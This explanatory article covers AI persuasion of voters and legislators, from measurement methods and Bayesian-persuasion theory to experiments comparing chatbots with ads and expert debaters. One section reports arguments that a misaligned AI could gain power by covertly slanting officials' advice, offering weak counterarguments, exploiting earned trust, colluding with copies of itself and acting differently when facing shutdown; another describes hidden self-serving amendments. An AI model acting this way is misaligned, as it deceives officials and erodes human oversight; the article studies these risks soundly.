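# AI persuasion of legislators and voters, and how it might be detected

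## What counts as political influence by an AI, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has political influence when it changes what voters think or what lawmakers and officials do. The systems involved are mostly large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation, summarise a document or draft a letter. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Campaigns, companies and governments can use these systems to try to influence public opinion, and researchers have been trying to measure the effect and find ways to detect it.

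AI can influence voters through text conversations. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in spring 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The sender was introduced as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that over 10,000 people wrote back and that software from a company named Convos replied to them. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a Republican strategist says that in such campaigns a person nearly always writes the opening text and the AI takes over once the voter responds.

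In a legislature, the official is more likely to start the exchange with the AI. An aide who is short of time might paste a long bill into an assistant and ask what the bill would do. Both chambers of the US Congress allow staff to use chatbots for official work, and aides use them to draft amendments and suggest questions for hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) opens with an aide who copied a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public record of the 2026 defence bill.

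Suppose an agency proposes a rule, asks the public for comments, and receives several thousand letters that make the same few points in different words, each under a different name. The agency may not be able to tell from the letters alone whether many citizens asked the same assistant for help, or a lobbying firm wrote the letters with an AI and signed them for people who had never heard of the rule. The second case would be astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of many citizens.

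### Persuasion, manipulation and covert influence

Persuasion changes someone's view by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation changes people's views or conduct by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Covert influence is influence whose source, purpose or sponsor is hidden from the person influenced. The sponsor is whoever the AI works for, whether a person, a company, a campaign or a state.

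It seems better to ask separately whether influence is open and whether it works through reasons. A think tank with a secret funder may publish an argument that is sound at every step, and this is covert influence even though any reader can check the reasoning. A campaign bot can name its sponsor and still manipulate a voter through guilt. Some philosophers would instead treat covert influence as a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for whom manipulation is hidden influence, and then raises the objection that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative.

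Research papers differ in how they use "persuasion" and "manipulation." *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both rational persuasion and manipulation. It also concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client in the same session. So when an experiment reports that an AI "persuaded" people, the figure measures how much their views changed, but not whether good reasons changed them.

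Accurate statements can also mislead people. During the first months of COVID-19 vaccination, the *Chicago Tribune* ran an accurate headline saying that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine and that federal officials were investigating. Readers who didn't know how many healthy people die in any two weeks without a vaccine could easily mistake a coincidence for a side effect. Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* reports that the headline reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. Researchers estimated that accurate but vaccine-sceptical stories like this one did 46 times more to lower people's intention to get vaccinated than the stories fact-checkers had flagged, mainly because many more people saw them.

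A bill summary can mislead in the same way if it lists five real benefits and leaves out the cost. Whether that is manipulation depends partly on what the reader had a right to expect. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader sincerely believes a conclusion and argues for it with true premises, but deliberately withholds a true fact that the listener might count against it. The term applies only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the withholding. A voter who knowingly texts with a candidate's bot should expect one side of the story, but an aide who asks a general-purpose assistant for a summary has no such warning. Breakey also excuses persuaders who leave something out for lack of space. Since summaries are always short of space, a suspicious omission will nearly always have a possible innocent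 explanation.

### The sponsor, the developer and the AI's own aim

Public discussion often conflates three different situations. A sponsor may use an AI as a tool, a developer may build a slant into an AI that other people use, or an AI may pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Any of these could produce the same slanted paragraph, so an investigator needs evidence beyond the text to tell them apart.

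A sponsor leaves the usual traces of an organised effort, such as contracts with a vendor, invoices, campaign-finance filings, lists of telephone numbers and logs of the conversations. There will also be written instructions, usually in a "system prompt", which an operator gives a model before any user types a word. Investigators who obtain these instructions can run the same model without them. If the one-sidedness disappears, it came from the sponsor. In Wisconsin none of this was necessary, because the group and its vendor described the project to reporters. A sponsor who wanted to stay hidden would have routed the money and the accounts through others, but someone would still have had to give the instructions.

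A slant that comes from the developer affects every customer at once, without any sponsor's instructions. Outsiders can look for it by putting many neutrally worded questions to the model, repeating them, and comparing the answers with those of rival systems. They cannot determine intent from the answers, because a model may lean one way either because its maker wanted it to or because its training text leaned that way and nobody corrected it. Telling the two apart would take training records, written guidelines for the model's behaviour and messages from the staff who tuned it, all of which the company holds. A single setting can affect thousands of licence-holders in Congress. The Copilot assistant that the House bought from Microsoft, for example, declines requests to criticise a party or politician, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. That setting is even-handed and visible to users, but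 a subtler one might favour one side without their noticing.

Showing that an AI pursued its own aim would take different evidence. Investigators would need to find that neither the sponsor's instructions nor the developer's recorded decisions explain the behaviour. They would then want to see the model push towards the same outcome across unrelated tasks, find another way when blocked, or behave differently when it has signs that it is being tested. Any written reasoning in which the model names the goal would also help. "Aim" need not imply a human-like mind here. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts a working definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a definition of manipulation that includes intent requires a way to measure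 it, while a definition that leaves it out will cover too much.

A single misleading summary would prove very little about whether the model that wrote it was pursuing a goal. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, lists selective evidence among the faults that require no goal, and true claims with a misleading frame among the strategies of a goal-directed system. The two can read exactly alike in a finished memo.

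In nearly all experiments on political persuasion, researchers tell the model what to argue for, as a sponsor would. Even when Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) let a model choose its methods in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they first gave it a covert goal. Such results help show what an AI could do for a sponsor, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would try to persuade people unasked.

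### How an experiment measures influence

If a hundred people like a tax better after talking to a chatbot about it, the chatbot may have convinced them. They may also have warmed to the tax just by thinking about it for ten minutes, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To separate these possibilities, an experiment randomly assigns people to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a comparison group. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the persuasive chatbot or from chance.

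What a measured effect means depends on what the comparison group did. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the comparison group chatted with the same kind of bot about travel, which removes the effect of merely using a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already favoured one side, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The two studies therefore measure different quantities, even when both report results in points on the same scale.

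Studies usually measure attitudes on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a common design in which participants answer the same three questions about an issue on this scale before and after a conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude between the people exposed to persuasion and the comparison group.

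In an invented example, five people talk to a chatbot that argues for a new bus levy, and five others talk to one about holidays.

| Group | Support before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy chatbot | 20, 35, 50, 60, 75 (average 48) | 34, 43, 62, 66, 85 (average 58) | +10 |
| Holiday chatbot | 22, 37, 46, 60, 75 (average 48) | 24, 37, 51, 61, 77 (average 50) | +2 |

Support for the levy rose by 10 points, to 58, among people who heard the case for it, and by 2 points, to 50, among those who didn't. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, or 8 points.

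To compare this effect with one from a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The starting scores here have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the 8-point effect is 8/21, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, the natural unit is the percentage point. If 30% of one group sign and 20% of the other, the effect is 10 percentage points, which is not the same as a 10-point difference on an attitude scale.

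An estimate from only ten people could easily be misleading. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. In the example, the interval calculated from each person's change runs from about 4 to 12 points. Researchers ask people twice because it narrows this interval. If they had skipped the first questionnaire and compared only the final scores, the estimate would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about −22 to +38, and they could not rule out that the chatbot had pushed opinion in the opposite direction. Adding participants also narrows the interval, but it takes four times as many to halve its width.

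Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens a shift of about 10 points, slightly more than the 8 in the invented example, to someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer and still preferring wine. The average also doesn't show whose views changed. In the example, two people in each group began above 50 and three in each group ended there, so the chatbot had a real persuasive effect but produced no more supporters than there were in the other group.

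These measurements are taken within minutes of a conversation, so they cannot show whether the change lasts. To find out, researchers ask both groups the same questions again weeks later. If the 8-point gap has shrunk to 3, three-eighths of the effect remains, provided that the people who answered the second time resemble those who did not.

### From an attitude to a law

A change in attitude may not change how someone intends to vote. A voter may come to rate a candidate's housing policy 8 points higher and still prefer the opponent, out of party loyalty or because another issue matters more. Researchers can measure intentions as easily as attitudes, using the same survey and random assignment. But if the election is some weeks away, they will find it harder to attribute a voter's intention on election day to the AI, because rival campaigns, friends and the news will also have had a chance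 to influence the voter by then.

Effects on votes are harder to measure because the ballot is secret. In the United States, public records generally show whether a person voted, but never for whom. To study vote choice, researchers must either trust what people report or assign whole precincts at random and compare the counts. Nobody reported doing so in Wisconsin. Taylor won easily and would probably have won without a chatbot, and fewer than one in a hundred of the people texted wrote back. Even if one in ten of the 10,000 who replied had switched sides because of the exchange, which is a generous guess, that would be about a thousand votes.

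Researchers sometimes estimate effects on behaviour from people's stated intentions. The vaccine study that Walsh describes combined intentions measured in a survey with the number of views on Facebook, and concluded that about 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated had they not seen the sceptical stories. This estimate depends on the assumption that people do what they say they intend to do. Such estimates call for caution in politics, where Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that the versions of a chatbot that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures on real petitions.

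Researchers cannot use random assignment to measure a chatbot's influence on a law. A legislature passes a given act only once, after committee hearings, amendments, party bargaining, lobbying and perhaps an election, and there is no otherwise identical legislature without the chatbot for comparison. Investigators have to rely on drafts, prompts, emails and passages of a bill that match an assistant's output. The pasted reply in the defence bill is about as clear as such evidence gets, but it shows only that a chatbot wrote the summary of one amendment. To show influence on the law, investigators would also have to show that a member relied on the summary, that it changed the member's vote, and that the vote changed the result.

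## Theory: how an informed party can sway a legislature without lying

A lobbyist can report every finding honestly and still win votes for bills that a fully informed legislator would reject. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how with a model in which everyone reasons perfectly, using Bayes's rule to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant before reporting to a judge, and the same numbers apply equally to a lobbyist and a legislator.

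### An honest study that doubles the yes votes

Suppose a legislator will vote for a bill if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. She starts at 30%, so without more information she votes no. A lobbyist wants the bill to pass whether or not it is good. He commissions a study and must publish the result, but he chooses the design, including the data, the outcomes to measure and the period to cover. He picks a design that always produces a favourable result if the bill is good, and produces one with probability 3/7 if the bill is bad. The legislator knows these probabilities.

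Of 100 such bills, 30 would be good and 70 bad. All 30 good bills get a favourable result, and so do 3/7 of the 70 bad ones, which is another 30.

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Good bills (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Bad bills (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Her vote | Yes on 60 | No on 40 |

After a favourable result, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the bill is good:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

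That is just enough for her to vote yes. She votes yes 60% of the time, although she knows that only 30% of such bills are good and that the lobbyist designed the study to win her vote. If the study never made a mistake, she would vote yes only 30% of the time.

The design works because the legislator's vote depends only on whether her belief that a bill is good reaches 50%. An unfavourable result lowers that belief from 30% to zero, which does not hurt the lobbyist, since she would have voted no anyway. Giving 40 of the bad bills unfavourable results makes a favourable result credible enough to win her vote on the other 30. If the design passed half of the bad bills, a favourable result would raise her belief to only about 46%, and she would vote no every time. The largest share of yes votes the lobbyist can win is her starting belief divided by the belief she requires, which here is 0.3/0.5,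 or 60%.

The study also doesn't make her decisions more accurate. Without it, she would reject all 100 bills and be right about the 70 bad ones. With it, she is right about the 30 good bills and 40 of the bad ones, which is again 70. An error-free study would have made her right about all 100.

A fact-checker would find that the researchers followed their stated method and reported their results accurately. The study is slanted because the lobbyist chose a design that favours three in every seven bad bills. To detect the slant, the checker would need to know how often the method favours bad bills, which one result for one bill cannot show. This is persuasion because the legislator knows the error rate and can discount the result. If the lobbyist let her believe that the study never erred, it would be manipulation, and he could win more than 60% of the time.

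In the model, the lobbyist cannot change the design or suppress the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption, but point to settings that come close, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a persuader who can't bind himself in this way never does better against a rational listener, so 60% is a ceiling. In practice sponsors can, for example, fund many studies and publicise the ones they like.

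Kamenica and Gentzkow's own lobbying example gives a quite different result. In it, a politician sets a policy that can vary continuously, such as a tax rate, at her best estimate of what is right for society. The lobbyist's preferred rate is a weighted average of the right rate and a fixed extreme. He does best by paying for a study that reveals everything if the right rate has more than half the weight, and by paying for no study if it has less. This fits poorly with the common finding that industry-funded studies favour industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience for such studies may not be fully rational, that sponsors may distort results afterwards, or that real incentives may differ from those in the example. A yes-or-no vote is one such difference, because it gives the lobbyist a threshold to aim for.

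### Free labour for friendly offices

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by arguing that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to allies rather than an attempt to change minds. In their account, lobbyists supply research, drafting and political intelligence to offices that share their group's goal but lack the staff to pursue it. The paper cites a senator who said lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours of reading to learn.

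A hypothetical example shows why lobbyists would favour their allies. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on clean air. A lobbyist gives it a finished speech that saves 10 hours. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, it acts as if it had 50 hours and gives clean air 12.5, so 7.5 of the extra 10 hours go to other issues. If the office had already been spending 30 of its 40 hours on clean air, 7.5 of the extra 10 would go to clean air.

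The lobbyist can do better by matching the office's work hour for hour. The first office's 10 hours then produce 20 hours of work on clean air, and the offer may also draw staff away from other issues. Hall and Deardorff think a matching grant describes real lobbying more closely, because a legislator has to contribute things a lobbyist can't, such as access to the process and standing with colleagues.

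In this account, the lobbyist and the legislator want the same thing, so neither has a reason to lie. The lobbyist does best by giving the legislator good information, and the legislator can sincerely say that nobody pressured her. But the legislature as a whole works hardest for the groups that can afford lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff conclude that representation can suffer even though no individual representative has done anything wrong.

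If AI made research and drafting almost free, an office with a good assistant would depend less on a lobbyist's draft, and a group with little money could produce analysis that only rich groups could once afford. But lobbyists would no longer have to ration their help. Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will seldom assist uncommitted members because the help might be wasted, but that risk would matter much less if the help cost almost nothing. Legislators' time would stay as scarce as before, so offices that received ten times as many drafts, with the same number of people to read them, would probably adopt more text that nobody had read closely.

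In Hall and Deardorff's account, legislators can trust a lobbyist's work because the lobbyist's group has made its position clear in testimony, reports and press releases. Free labour from a general-purpose assistant comes with no such public statement of interest.

### Two votes out of a hundred

When 100 legislators split 51 to 49, one change of mind ties the vote and two reverse it. In an electorate of a million people with the same split, 10,000 changes would tie the result and 10,001 would reverse it. A sponsor with a million dollars could spend a dollar on each voter or half a million on each of two legislators. In a committee of 15 that splits 8 to 7, a single change of mind reverses the result.

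A sponsor who needs the votes of two particular members also gains if both rely on the same source. Suppose both start at 30% and need to reach 50%, as in the example above. If they read the same study, both vote yes 60% of the time. If each reads a separate study with the same design but independent errors, both vote yes only about 43% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 × 3/7). An assistant that every office uses could be a shared source, because the same omission might reach both members.

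Legislators are harder to move than this arithmetic suggests. Hall and Deardorff expect direct lobbying to aim at changing a member's position only when her preference is weak, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the outcome is in doubt. They think these conditions rarely occur together. Most members have several reasons for their positions, and legislators often settle the important details in committee or in private before the final vote.

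### Amendments too small to notice

A sponsor can get a provision passed without changing anyone's mind if legislators don't notice what they are voting for. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) warn that AI could make this tactic cheap. They focus on "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. In Massachusetts, for example, a 2013 bill restricted the commercial use of data from schoolchildren who used online services. It appealed to privacy advocates, but a legislator had introduced it at the request of Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

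McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that some lobbyists' comments went directly into amendments, and that contributions to particular senators on the committee raised an amendment's chances of passing. Schneier and Sanders take this as evidence that a computer model can predict which amendments will pass and what will improve their chances.

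The imagined system would first propose changes to a bill. Developers would train a language model on past amendments and the bills they belonged to, so that it could draft new ones in the right style. The system would also judge whether a reader would notice that a change mattered. Language models already summarise laws in ways that match what people consider essential, so a busy reader may also miss a change that the summary leaves out. In an invented example, a tax credit covers plants "operating" before a certain date, and an amendment changes the word to "licensed", which benefits the only company with a plant that was licensed but never opened.

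Next, the system would estimate who gains. Economists can model how a rule affects a company's profits, and the software could use those estimates to choose among drafts. Schneier and Sanders think the hard part is turning legal wording into figures that an economic model can use. Finally, the system would plan the lobbying by treating legislators, donors and groups as a network and estimating, for instance, whether a contribution of a given size would change a member's vote.

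Together, these parts could search millions of possible amendments for the few that would be both profitable and likely to pass. Schneier and Sanders called the use of such a system hypothetical in 2023, and experiments are needed to test whether models can draft amendments that experts overlook. Schneier and Sanders also point out that software can't supply money or access, so it would mainly help people who already have both. They expect the largest change in state and local politics, where seats are cheap to contest and a lobbyist could use AI to work in many places at once.

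This influence is covert because the amendment's purpose is hidden, even though its text is public. Opponents could use similar software to look for who gains from each change in the published text, but they would have to do so before the vote. Schneier and Sanders therefore recommend narrower bills and more time between an amendment and a vote. They put little hope in detecting AI-written text, because human lobbyists would revise the system's output.

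### An AI persuading for its own ends

In all these cases a person chooses the goal. Some writers on AI risk argue that a capable AI with its own goal would use the same methods, because persuasion would be its easiest way to gain power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out most of the steps in this argument.

The argument starts with training that leaves an AI with a goal its developers did not intend. In a well-known example the paper gives, researchers rewarded a program playing a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level. The next step is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. Such a system would need people to supply its electricity and hardware until robots could do so. In a government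 or company with a strong hierarchy, it would only need to influence the leaders, who direct everyone else. It might seek more data centres and less AI regulation from a legislature.

Persuasion would take little extra effort for an AI that already advises officials, because its ordinary work is to choose what they read. Other ways of gaining power are riskier. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that partly influencing the world's values may offer an AI a better expected return than an all-out attempt at total control with a small chance of success. If an all-out attempt has a 1% chance of achieving the whole goal, and quiet influence has a 50% chance of achieving a tenth of it, quiet influence is worth five times as much on average. These figures are invented, and different ones could easily reverse the result. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* stresses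 that an AI that could not easily take over would face real trade-offs, including whether to seek power at all.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* contends that such an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans, though its author later doubted that AI would reach that level soon. Persuasiveness has helped people have children for a very long time, so evolution may have made humans hard to beat at it.

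*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes persuasion that relies more on trust than on eloquence. In its example, an AI that has given a politician excellent advice for months tells her that her longtime adviser is undermining her. A think-tank report and emails from constituents seem to confirm this, but they come from the AI or reach her because the AI promoted them. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments. The accusation is false, but the essay adds that an AI could often persuade without explicit lies by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest.

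The scenario assumes an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, and developers who cannot reliably control its aims. One commenter objects that human technical advisers also have biases and agendas, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter thinks the danger would come when officials can no longer follow the issues and have to defer to the AI, which would depend more on the AI's competence than on any special power to persuade. The essay's author replies that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves, whereas an AI could advise many of them and also summarise the documents they would use to check its advice.

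This disagreement affects where to look for safeguards. Officials could be warier of moving arguments if the danger is the AI's eloquence, but if the danger is their dependence on its advice, they need a way to check that advice without using the same AI. Either way, the argument only describes what an AI would do if it had such an aim and could plan how to achieve it.

### Rivals, reputation and party

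Rival persuaders can undo the lobbyist's 60% success rate. Suppose an opponent of the bill can commission a second study after the lobbyist publishes his. A favourable first result has left the legislator exactly 50% sure the bill is good, so the slightest bad news changes her vote. The opponent chooses a test that confirms 4% of good bills and no bad ones. In 98 cases out of 100 the test doesn't confirm the bill, her belief falls to about 49%, and she votes no, although the opponent hasn't lied either. A lobbyist who expects this does best to pay for a study that never errs, because the opponent's study can't sway a legislator who is already certain. He then wins 30% of the time, and she always votes correctly.

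Competition between persuaders does not always bring out more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that its effect depends on which kinds of study each side can run. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, find that more competition tends to bring out more information when every persuader can choose any design, including one whose results track a rival's. In a laboratory test by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did alone.

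The legislator may gain even if she deals with only one persuader, as long as she can choose which one. In the model of *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), persuaders commit to their studies before she chooses a persuader. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, she gets all the benefit of the information.

All of this requires a rival who investigates and a legislator who hears what the rival finds. Hall and Deardorff's account gives reason for doubt, because they expect each side to lobby its own allies, so that opposing lobbyists seldom work on the same member. A hidden amendment may have no organised opponent. Rival AIs would help only if they did not share a blind spot or a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers collusion especially likely between copies of the same system. Two offices that consult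 the same model therefore get advice that is far from independent.

Lobbyists' concern for their reputations protects legislators well against lies, but less well against a slanted selection of true statements, where there may be no particular statement to catch. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill, and that even a reputation for evasiveness can make a lobbyist lose access. Repeated dealings can also help a manipulator. An AI that answers many routine questions correctly earns trust that it could exploit on the one question that matters to its aim. The risk of losing that trust would restrain it only while it expected to keep advising, so an AI about to be shut down or replaced would have less to lose.

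Members are harder to sway when their party or constituents have taken a position. Suppose a member's party opposes the bill, and she would need to be 90% sure of its merits to defy her colleagues. If she starts at 30%, the most persuasive honest study would win her vote only a third of the time (0.3/0.9), compared with 30% for an error-free study. A sponsor might then try to change what she thinks her constituents want. Hall and Deardorff expect a successful grass-roots campaign to make allies work harder, make opponents less active and win over some members in the middle. Forged letters could have the same effects if legislators believed they were real. On many technical provisions, though, the party has no position and no constituent has written in, so a member may have little to rely on except the summary she is given.

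## Experiments: how far conversation with an AI moves voters

In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election. They exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its case to each person's stated preferences. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the candidate the AI argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

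The AI had more effect on people who initially opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed with it. It was also more persuasive when it discussed the candidate's policies rather than personality. Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, because a change in attitude may not change a vote.

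Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics. In Massachusetts, the shift reached double digits. Most voters had probably heard a great deal about Trump and Harris and much less about psychedelics, so the AI had more to tell them about the drugs. In line with this explanation, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites experiments on ordinary campaigns in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

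That paper, published in *Science* the same month, reports a much larger study, on policies instead of candidates. Its researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited British adults through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. They collected 76,977 responses between December 2024 and May 2025, covering more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 models about 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns on average, or about nine minutes.

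Participants ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the position the AI argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with that position.

Some of this effect comes from the conversation itself. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points further. But in two US studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments had enough participants to detect differences of a point or two, which may explain part of the disagreement.

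### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertising from earlier experiments, which had different participants and settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested an advertisement and several chatbots side by side. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and asked each about either raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

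On the immigration question, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the policy, or discuss the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Compared with the unrelated video, the advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they are not comparable with the average shifts in the British experiments.

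The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the screen blank where the advertisement should have played. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from an earlier study with a nearly identical setting. After they adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, the advertisement had raised opposition to the increase by 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

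The advertisement took a minute at most, while in a typical chat the chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The result shows that a chat moves people more than an advertisement when they pay full attention to both. The AI's arguments were not necessarily better than the advocate's, since the chatbot had far more time to make them and could respond to objections.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, and this time each chatbot argued against whatever the participant already believed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the largest share, 18.7 percentage points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8). These averages are very uncertain because effects differed so much between issues and directions of argument, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from about 9 to 29 points. The estimates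 for the minimum wage alone were tighter, with Claude at 16.7 points and Grok at 10.7. Claude also came first and Grok last in most of the August comparisons, so Claude is probably more persuasive than Grok.

All four models moved people much further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. Claude won over 26.2% of opponents when it argued for the policies, net of the change in the comparison group, but only 11.8% of supporters when it argued against them. The models may argue the liberal side better, but the two groups may also have differed in how open they were to persuasion, since only opponents heard the liberal case and only supporters heard the conservative one. Conservatives who sign up for Prolific may also be unusual, and because the study covered only two issues, the gap may reflect something peculiar to those issues.

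### Chatbots against skilled people

A human persuader in the same chat window is a fairer comparison for an AI than an advertisement, which can't respond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. A website paired each participant with either a person or one of several AI models. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

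Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy positions. The human persuaders ranged from random Prolific workers to debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
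| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried hard to make the human side strong. Only about the top tenth of the 1,154 people who started the tournament went on to face the AI. The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue best, and their bonus for each conversation depended on how they did relative to the AI. Prizes for the best performers went up to £1,000. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

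Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none matched the AI. The best, a debater, had an effect of 9.9 points against the AI's 13.9. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

Practice with the AI did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. When they then argued the same issues again, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point,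 which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in each experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards.

The chat format may have made the humans less persuasive. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the humans could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can prepare answers to common objections and paste them in. People could also be more persuasive face to face than when typing, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that video has shown only a small advantage over text in other studies of political messages.

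The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Afterwards they could give the charity any amount of the £1 bonus they had received for participating. Those who had talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the comparison group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

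The donation result is the best evidence here that an AI's advantage can extend to what people do, but giving up to a pound from an unexpected bonus is a small sacrifice. The researchers also told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, instead of relying on what had worked for changing opinions, because their earlier petition study had found such facts effective for political action. In that study, the most persuasive chatbots did not win the most signatures, so the donation result does not imply that the most persuasive chatbot on a tax question would also be the best at getting people to vote.

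### Size, training, instructions and personal data

A sponsor who wants a more persuasive chatbot could use a bigger model, train it further, give it better instructions or supply it with information about each voter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates the effect of each separately.

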